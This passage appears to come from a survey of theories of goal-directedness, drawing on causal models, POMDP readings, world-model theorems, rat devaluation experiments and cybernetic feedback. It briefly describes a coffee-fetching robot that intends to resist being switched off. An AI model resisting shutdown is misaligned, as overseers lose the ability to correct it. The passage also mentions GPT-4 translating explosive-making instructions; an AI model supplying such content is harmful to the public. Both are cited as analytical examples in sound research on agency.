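Changing the environment can settle some of these questions. If a warm lamp always hangs above the cheese, our mouse scores 0.19 for both warmth and cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might separate true goals from accidental ones by intervening and seeing which goal still predicts the behaviour. For example, the experimenter could toss a second coin to decide which arm gets the lamp. If the mouse is after cheese, it will still score 0.19 for cheese but will drop to 0 for warmth. If it is after warmth, the scores will be reversed.

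## When a system can be read as having beliefs and goals

MEG and the comparison of agents with devices both measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a pass-or-fail test instead. They assume that we already know how a system works inside, and ask whether we can read its internal states as beliefs, and its outputs as rational choices given those beliefs, without contradiction.

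### Two conditions

The system is a machine with internal states. At each step it gives an output that depends only on its current state, receives an input, and moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random.

To read the machine as an agent, we need a decision problem for it to solve. Biehl and Virgo use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is an MDP whose states the agent can't see. It receives only signals that depend on the hidden state, so it has to act on probabilities. We also need an *interpretation map* ψ, which gives each internal state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. We read ψ(m) as what the machine believes when it is in state m. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

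- When an input takes the machine from state m to state m′, ψ(m′) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives to someone who believed ψ(m), took the machine's action and then observed that input.
- In every state, the machine's output ω(m) is the best action given its belief: ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP.

The hidden states and the rewards belong to the reading and need not exist anywhere in the world. The machine never receives the rewards.

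The robot mouse that turns towards the stronger smell can pass this test with only two internal states, L and R. A smell from the left puts it in L and a smell from the right puts it in R, whatever state it was in before. In L it turns left, and in R it turns right. For the decision problem, suppose that a coin toss places the cheese before each run, that the smell comes from the correct side 80% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it. After a smell from the left, Bayes' rule gives

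P(cheese on the left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

We therefore read L as "the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8" and R as the reverse. Old smells carry no information about a new coin toss, so the correct belief depends only on the latest smell, just as the robot's state does, which meets the first condition. In L, turning left has an expected reward of 0.8 and turning right has 0.2, and neither affects later runs, so the robot takes the best action. The same is true in R with the directions swapped, so the robot passes.

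Biehl and Virgo stress that the beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. If an experimenter sprays the smell of cheese at the end of an empty arm, the robot still passes, because its turn is the best one given the beliefs we attribute to it. A mouse in this position scored 0 under MEG.

In another way, the test is stricter than MEG. Suppose a fault sometimes puts the robot in R after a smell from the left. Bayes' rule allows only one belief after that smell, so L and R would have to stand for the same belief, and one belief can't have both "turn left" and "turn right" as its chosen action. The robot then fails the test for every decision problem in which a smell from the left can occur, even if it finds the cheese 99% of the time. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they leave out approximate reasoning, which is presumably the only kind animals do.

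### Whether so simple a machine should count

The two-state robot meets Biehl and Virgo's definition with only one bit of memory, which shows how little the definition requires. It is hard to accept that this bit is a belief about cheese. Biehl and Virgo offer the definition as one example of what a formal account could look like, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

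We chose the figure of 0.8ourselves, and the robot would still pass if we had assumed that the smell indicates the correct side 60% or 99% of the time. We could also reverse the reading and say that the robot wants to avoid the cheese and believes the smell usually comes from the side without cheese. A smell from the left then makes it think the cheese is probably on the right, so it turns left.

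One reading even fits every machine whose inputs fully determine its next state, such as a vending machine. We can say the machine believes that the world contains an exact copy of itself, which receives the same inputs, and that it wants its outputs to match the copy's. Its belief about the copy's state is always up to date because the machine is in that state itself, and their outputs always match. This is Shah's tailor-made utility function with beliefs added. So passing the test can't separate agents from vending machines unless we have some reason to prefer one reading to another.

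### Beliefs and desires in one state

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by its behaviour, without referring to its internal states. This behaviour includes how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The robot with a map and the robot with two smell sensors are therefore the same system if they would act alike in every situation.

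Here, a reading of a system is an imagined environment that reacts to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal. The system may be unable to detect this signal. The reading fits if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce the signal at least once. McGregor and colleagues say such an environment describes a *normative-epistemic state*, because it specifies both what the system believes about the world and what it is trying to do.

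These two parts can't always be separated. Suppose a woman wants to warn a friend, who is at his office with probability 0.9 and otherwise at home. She leaves a message at the office, which he will hear if he is there, and has time for one more call. She should call his home, even though he is probably at the office, because the message will reach him if he is there. Calling his home raises the chance that he is warned from 0.9 to 1, whereas calling the office again wouldn't change it.

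McGregor and colleagues give an abstract case with the same odds. They also prove that if a reading fits a system now, it will still fit after the next step, provided we update it by Bayes' rule on the system's action, its input, and the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. They call this kind of update *value-laden filtering*. In our example, the woman now acts as if she were sure her friend was at home. But we can also say that she still thinks he is probably at the office, and that reaching him there twice doesn't count as a second success. McGregor and colleagues prove that a reading of this second kind, which needs only the ordinary Bayes' rule, is always available. Her behaviour fits both readings, so the beliefs we attribute to her depend on which goal we assume she has.

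The proofs are in a companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which defines systems by *coinduction*. An ordinary inductive definition starts from a simplest case and builds up, as we can reach any whole number by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. An interaction that never ends has no simplest case, so a coinductive definition describes what a thing does next and what it then becomes. Here, a system is anything that gives an output, takes an input and becomes another system of this kind. McGregor and colleagues say that they could have reached the same results without coinduction. It is useful because what remains of a system's behaviour after each step is also a system, with its own readings.

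### Agents with limited minds

Every system has some reading in this framework, even if it is only one in which all behaviour succeeds equally often. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system is the *only* optimal one for some reading exactly when it is deterministic. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and the mixture is optimal only if each of them is. So we can't read a mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five as an ideal seeker of cheese, because going the wrong way every time would then have to be just as good.

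To allow for imperfect agents, McGregor and colleagues compare a system only with others that share its limits. They use a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. A driver has to take the second of two exits that look the same, but he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest when p is 1/2, so the best rule he can follow is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time.

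The update rule fails for this driver. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated reading is that home is at the next one, so he should certainly turn off. He tosses his coin again instead, which doesn't fit that reading. The rule works for any class of agents that can follow one member's policy up to some point and another's afterwards, but a driver without memory can't switch at the right point. The problem can also arise without randomness. The second paper constructs a deterministic agent that has just enough memory for the main part of its task but also needs some for the opening move.

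### A world model in the policy

All these readings are our own interpretations of the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some agents we can find out what the policy implies about the real world. These agents are goal-conditioned, so we can give them goals. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and each subgoal is to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's *depth* n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

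Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, but we don't know that figure. We give the robot the goal of either raising its left arm and then having the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or raising its right arm and then having the door open more than r times. The arm it raises shows which result its policy favours. The probability of at most 6 openings is 0.35, and of at most 7 it is 0.62, so a perfect agent raises its right arm for every r up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. From this switch we can infer that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

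Richens and colleagues show that we can estimate every transition probability P in the environment this way, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, where P is 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. An agent may still be ignorant of rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could estimate its probability wrongly by 1.5 percentage points, and might treat it as impossible.

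At the other extreme, an agent that pursues only results at the next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing its policy doesn't usefully narrow down the transition probabilities. This fits what we found with the two-state robot, whose smell sensor could have been 60% or 99% reliable.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see them and get from any one to any other, that the probabilities don't change, and that the agent never acts at random. The agent must also be competent at every goal used in the test. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the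 rate in the formula.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act at random. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half. In the door example, a robot that tossed a coin to choose an arm and then pushed the door as instructed would succeed half the time whatever r was. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, yet its choice of arm would reveal nothing about r.

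The theorem concerns the information an agent contains. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, though no part of it would represent the door. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, so a realist about goals would still want to examine how the agent works internally.

### What behaviour leaves open

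In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether we can predict what an agent will do in a new environment. They make generous assumptions: we know the agent's goal, we have watched it act in another environment, and it correctly predicts the effect of each of its decisions there.

In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients, two in five of whom have good blood pressure. Among patients with good blood pressure, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 works for all. Among the rest, each treatment works for one in three. Treatment 1 is clearly better, and the AI knows this. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. We can't be sure that the AI will stay with treatment 1, even though it seems obvious that it should.

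Three in five patients used to have poor blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once a drug has improved it. The patients we have seen contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's lead over treatment 0. The others could raise or lower that lead by up to 0.6, so the total lies anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on every past observation, and the AI may have learned either one. In the first, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, the figures are 40% and 80%.

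Bellot and colleagues also prove when we can rule a decision out. If four patients in five had good blood pressure from the start, with the same response rates, treatment 1 would have a known lead of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the unseen fifth could reduce that lead by at most 0.2. An AI that maximises recoveries would then have to avoid treatment 0. We can therefore make the best predictions for conditions that were already common during observation. They add that we can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

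This is compatible with the world-model theorem. An agent can pursue any goal in a familiar environment if it knows what follows each action, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires that causal knowledge, so success at many goals doesn't guarantee that an agent can adapt.

### How much the choice of reading matters

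McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that a system has many readings, because taking the intentional stance is a choice anyway. That is reasonable if we only want to know which descriptions are permissible, but it is a serious weakness if we want to know which systems are agents. They admit that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. The second paper goes further by questioning whether tests like the one in *Agents and Devices* can tell agents from other systems at all. But its theorem gives all readings equal weight, whereas Orseau and colleagues give less weight to complicated ones. A reading of the vending machine that includes a complete copy of the machine would gain nothing over a plain description of how it works.

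How much this affects prediction depends on how much of the system's behaviour we have seen. If we knew what it would do after every possible input, two readings that fitted that behaviour equally well would always predict the same next move. We usually know much less, so their predictions can differ. A mouse that likes cheese and trusts its nose behaves in our maze exactly like one that dislikes cheese and thinks its nose misleads it. If we put the cheese behind glass, where the mouse can see it but not smell it, the first should approach and the second should keep away, as long as both trust their eyes. We can't run this test on the two-state robot because it has no eyes, and there may be nothing more to find out about its goals.

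## Sensitivity to consequences as the mark of a goal

We could learn more by putting a mouse's cheese behind glass than by watching another hundred ordinary runs, because we would see how the mouse responds to a change. Some accounts base their definition on this kind of test, so that behaviour is goal-directed if it would change when its consequences changed, or when the agent stopped valuing them.

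### Two criteria from animal learning

A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it often. It might do so because it wants food and knows that pressing brings it. Or each delivery of food might have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses without expecting anything. To separate these explanations, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria. An action is goal-directed only if it depends on

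- the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome, and
- the value that the outcome has for the animal now.

An experimenter can test the first by changing what the action does. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks twice as fast as they ran towards it, and came closer if they ran away. The chicks kept running after it. They presumably wanted the food, but their running didn't depend on what it achieved. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that passes such a test, because it stops going to the old place when the experimenter moves the water in a maze.

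The usual test of the second criterion is *outcome devaluation*, in which experimenters make the reward worthless and check whether the animal stops working for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) let hungry rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind for free. They then made the rats ill after eating, so that one group learned to dislike the food it had earned and a control group learned to dislike the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the group that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group.

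No food arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing that the lever now produced food they disliked. They had to combine what they remembered about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The illness alone can't explain the result, because a later test confirmed that the control group disliked the free food about as much as the other group disliked the lever food. If the rats had only linked the lever with a movement, both groups should have pressed equally often.

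An animal can pass both tests without thinking about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, separates actions that serve a purpose from actions that the agent also takes to be reasonable. We may run for a bus without having considered whether we hope to reach it in time or hope the driver will see us and wait. Butterfill thinks rats, dogs and infants act purposively only in this unreflective way.

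### When the rat keeps pressing

A rat may fail the devaluation test because it doesn't yet know that it dislikes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In one session, the reward was sugar water. Straight after that session, eight rats had an injection that made them ill. The other eight had it six hours later, too late to affect how they felt about the sugar. Before the injections, the groups had behaved almost identically, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times.

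The next day, with no sugar available, the groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second less. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the sugar, and half tasted it again before the test. Tasting it again made them perform the first action less than the others, but didn't affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has experienced, so the rat has to taste the sugar again to find out that it is now unpleasant. The second action, the last before the reward, depends more on the rat's simpler learning that one event signals another.

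Long training also makes rats less sensitive to consequences. In 1982, Adams found that devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500. The standard interpretation is that pressing had become a habit in the rats with more training. On this view, a rat can press a lever to get food one week and out of habit a few weeks later, and its behavior looks the same until something changes, such as the value of the food.

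But insensitivity after long training isn't always permanent. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, found that making rats less hungry didn't detectably reduce their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. For rats with long training, this experience had no reliable effect in the first two experiments, but it did have one in the last, where they were given more of it. The effect of devaluation can also depend on where the rat learns to dislike the food. *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, by Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), found this in rats that approached and handled a lever because it signalled food. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence that an animal has no goal.

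Psychologists have had trouble producing such habits in people. In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing. But in 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through long training, one of them using a version of the same task. People do have habits, so the laboratory training may have been too short, or the test may have prompted people to think about what they were doing.

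### Finding the agent in a diagram

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to any system that a causal model can describe. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to get stuck in a pipe reduces the flow as well as any valve could, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

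Their mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose (X) with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right therefore has an expected utility of

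0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left has 0.30.

Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of these quantities, which specifies how it depends on the others. M(D) is the mouse's rule for choosing, M(X) is how slippery the ice is, and M(U) is where the cheese usually is. We then change one mechanism at a time and see whether the mouse's rule changes:

| Change | Expected utility of right | Expected utility of left | Best choice |
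|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice sends the mouse the wrong way with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| A coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it is | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

If the mouse adapts to the second and third rows, we draw arrows from M(U) and M(X) to M(D). The mouse must be able to learn about each change, for example over many runs. Otherwise it may fail to adapt for the same reason as a rat that hasn't tasted the sugar again.

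Both arrows show that the mouse adapts, but only one of them points to its goal. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from M(W) to M(V) *terminal* if M(V)

- still responds to M(W) when W can no longer affect anything else, and
- stops responding to M(W) when V can no longer affect anything.

V is then a decision and W is a utility. The arrow from M(U) to M(D) is terminal. The first condition holds because nothing in the model depends on U, and the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was if its choice didn't affect its position. The arrow from M(X) isn't terminal, because once a coin toss decides who gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. Under this method, D is therefore a decision, getting cheese is the goal, and being on the correct square is only a means to it.

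This procedure provably finds the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions, including that agents choose the best action after every change and never switch between equally good rules without a reason. Most causal models assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. For example, moving a town up a mountain makes it colder without changing the law that relates altitude to temperature. An agent's rule is an exception because it responds to changes in other mechanisms.

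### A thermostat and its designers

A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, but Kenton and colleagues require more than this of an agent. Let S be whether the thermostat switches the heater on, and R be the temperature of the room afterwards. Suppose we replace the heater with a cooler, which changes M(R), the mechanism by which S affects R. The thermostat will still switch the device on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. Its rule for switching, M(S), hasn't responded to the change in M(R), so S isn't a decision and the thermostat isn't an agent.

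Including the designers changes the result. If they had known about the cooler, they would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was too warm. If the switch had no effect on the room, they would have had no reason to care what the device did. The arrow from M(R) to M(S) is now terminal, so S is a decision and R is a utility. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

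Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained program usually follows a fixed policy and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining it in the new environment would produce a different policy. They therefore regard the training process, but generally not the trained policy, as an agent. They consider this an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. However, it implies that the robot we see moving around may not itself have the goal.

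### Intended effects and side effects

An action usually has many effects, and the agent performs it for the sake of only some of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, identify these by asking whether the agent would still prefer the action if it made no difference to a given effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on their definition. Leaving out some details, an agent that follows policy π intends to cause a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

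E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y guaranteed to turn out as it would under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, starting the fire gives him 6 and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. If he were guaranteed the insurance anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he would not start the fire. He therefore intends to get the insurance. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, so he would still start the fire. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

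The definition also covers means to an end, so it helps explain what makes one step serve another, a question the tree of subgoals left open. When our robot fetches the key and unlocks the door, its discounted total is 0.387. If it were guaranteed to have the key, it could go straight to the door and get 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so it intends to have the key. If the door were guaranteed to be open, it could get 0.9³, or about 0.729, without the key, so it also intends to open the door. It doesn't intend to leave tracks on the floor, because guaranteeing the tracks wouldn't let it skip any steps. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off before it has finished. The robot intends to resist, although coffee is its only final goal.

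Sometimes an agent has several reasons for an act, and removing any one of them would not change its choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If the risk of jail is 15%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 70. Doing nothing would be worth 50 if one of the two were going to die anyway, and 100 if both were, so he would change his mind only if both were. The smallest set of outcomes that would change his choice if they were going to happen anyway contains both deaths, so he intends both. If Rufus's death were worth 100 and Sibella's nothing, he would intend only Rufus's.

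What someone intended can depend on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, Daniel can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has overheads of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and he would switch, which implies that he intended only to help the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he would give it up only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, which implies that he intended to help both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer, but people have to choose the set of alternatives that produces it.

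Ward and colleagues also object to the earlier definition's claim that an agent intends the best outcomes its action might lead to. Suppose a program recommends videos, and its best result is for the user to fall asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the program intends this, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision affects.

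Ward and colleagues test for intentions without knowing an agent's beliefs or utilities by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. One of their tests uses the video game CoinRun, in which the player has to reach a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. With the coin directly in front of it, this agent still carried on to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end, which suggests that it had intended to get the coin.

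The test is less reliable for language models, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed can also change its behavior for other reasons. GPT-4, a model from 2023, translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

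### Learning what an action leads to

Kenton and colleagues look at what a system would do if its actions had different effects, whereas Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how the system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must learn to produce an output in response to an internal state partly because that state indicates something about the world. For example, a bird may learn to peck when its visual system detects red pellets. The learning requirement excludes thermostats, which have such internal states but get their responses from a designer.

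Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions would make AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label images, an agent. During training, it received the correct label for each picture and adjusted its connections to make that label more likely. It learned to answer "panda" because certain internal patterns indicated pandas, so it meets the conditions. But its answers did not affect which picture came next, so it never had to learn their consequences.

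Reinforcement learning is different because the program's actions affect the situations it faces later, and its feedback doesn't identify the correct action. Butlin's example is DQN, the program that learned many Atari games but failed at Montezuma's Revenge. DQN corrects each estimate by part of the error, much as the corridor robot did. The error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus its original estimate.

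Suppose that pressing left earns 1 point and ends the game, while pressing right earns nothing but leads to a screen where the next press earns 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it goes right, its estimate for the second press rises to 5. The next time, the error for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going right rises to 2.25, which is more than the 1 point from going left. The program now goes right because of what that leads to. Butlin calls this *instrumental* behaviour and argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because they behave this way.

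But DQN would fail Dickinson's second test. Suppose we start the program on the second screen several times and replace the 10 points with a penalty. It will learn to avoid the second press, but its estimate for going right won't change until it goes right again, so it will still go right the first time it returns to the start. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that habits work like this, through stored values, whereas goal-directed behaviour uses a model of what each action leads to. Unlike DQN, the rats that tasted the sugar again performed the first action less without having to repeat the whole sequence. Butlin's criterion thus requires only that the agent's past learning was sensitive to consequences, while Dickinson's also requires its present behaviour to be.

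### What the modeller has to decide

MacDermott and colleagues agree that agents respond to reasons but object to the way Kenton and colleagues test for this. One objection is that someone has to decide in advance which variables are mechanisms. In our original maze, the mouse turns towards the side where it smells cheese. We can describe this as one rule applied in two situations, or as a rule that changes when the cheese moves. The causes and effects are the same in both descriptions, but the method finds an agent only if we label the position of the cheese as a mechanism. MEG avoids this problem because it uses ordinary causal models, but we still have to choose the target variables.

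The results also depend on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model of the icy floor leaves out the cheese, the method will identify being on the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. If the model includes the mouse's hunger as an effect of getting cheese, the cheese may count only as a means. In one kind of reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions using the rewards predicted by a *critic*. The method finds two agents in a detailed model of this system, but only one in a coarser model. It also merges a person and a robot into a single agent if they share a utility, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to correct in future work.

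MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. The method draws an arrow if the mouse's rule changes at all, so a mouse that adapts slightly counts the same as one that adapts completely. Devaluation experiments have less of this problem because they measure how much the rats' rate of pressing falls.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how many kinds of change a system can handle. A thermostat could check whether switching its device on makes the room warmer or colder, and reverse its rule if necessary. It would adapt to the cooler without its designers' help and so count as an agent in its own right. But if its switch instead opened a window, which would warm the room in summer and cool it in winter, a thermostat that checked only once would be wrong for half the year. A policy trained in many different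 environments might likewise adapt to some changes and need retraining for others, so whether it counts as an agent would depend on which changes we tried.

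## Goal-directedness as returning to a target after disturbance

A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees whether someone opens a window or lights a fire. Kenton and colleagues deny that this makes it an agent, because its rule would stay the same even if its switch had a different effect. Under an older, less demanding family of accounts, a system is goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same result despite disturbances. It needs no beliefs or representation of the goal, and it doesn't have to pass a devaluation test.

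### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call an object's behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. One example is a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock doesn't qualify, even though someone made it for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition.

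The torpedo uses *negative feedback*, which means that signals from the target tell it how far off course it is, and it steers to reduce the error. Suppose each correction turns the torpedo by k times its current error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

If the torpedo starts 8 degrees off course and k is 0.5, the error falls to 4, 2 and then 1. If k is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots further each time, with errors of −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that patients with damage to the cerebellum move in a similar way. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They therefore suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

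Feedback works better with prediction. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

Scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Negative feedback avoids this problem because a system that uses it, such as a homing torpedo, responds to its current error.

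Some purposeful movements are too fast for feedback. A snake may strike at a frog so quickly that nothing it sees after it starts can change the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify the strike as purposeful without feedback, yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. We could reconcile these claims by counting the signals the snake receives before it strikes as feedback, but then a mousetrap might also count as using feedback, because it responds to a signal from its target before snapping shut.

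### Persistence and plasticity

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite, in 1953, and Ernest Nagel, in 1961, described goal-directed behaviour by two features. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them as follows:

- *Plasticity*: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different routes.
- *Persistence*: when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.

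A falcon shows both when it hunts. It heads for its prey from anywhere in a field, and it changes course if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Parts of an animal can show both too. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. If the animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove more water from the blood and its muscles release less into it.

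Neither definition requires a mind or a designer, so the thermostat can be goal-directed by itself. It will fail if we replace its heater with a cooler, but this only shows that its persistence has limits.

A system that never reaches its goal, like the torpedo that keeps overshooting, is a harder case. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but it doesn't catch one from any position or by any route. Saying that it would have chased a mouse if one had appeared doesn't settle what it was waiting for, because it might also have chased a bird that landed there.

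Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making such "would have" claims precise either have counterexamples or become empty. Philosophers had the same trouble defining *dispositions*, for example when they tried to define a glass's fragility by what would happen if someone dropped it. Some now treat dispositions as basic properties, and Tugby explores doing the same for goal-directedness.

### The marble in the bowl

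The marble in a bowl passes both tests, since it settles at the bottom wherever we release it and returns after a push. To exclude it, we could require that someone take an interest in the outcome, but Bedau objects that undiscovered animals would then have no goals. Caring about where the marble ends up also doesn't give it a goal.

The 1943 classification excludes the marble because only *active* behaviour can be purposeful, and the marble's energy comes from our push. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also count a bird's soaring flight as passive, even though the bird may well be soaring towards its nest.

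Nagel's solution was to require that the variables controlling the system be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In a shallow bowl, the force pulling a marble back towards the centre is about twice as strong at 2 centimetres as at 1 centimetre, and the laws of physics allow no other combination of position and force. By contrast, a mammal can drink a lot while its kidneys are not working, for example because of disease.

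Nagel didn't make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries five versions of the condition and rejects them all:

| What the condition requires | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
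| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds separately to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they work by matching one to the other |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

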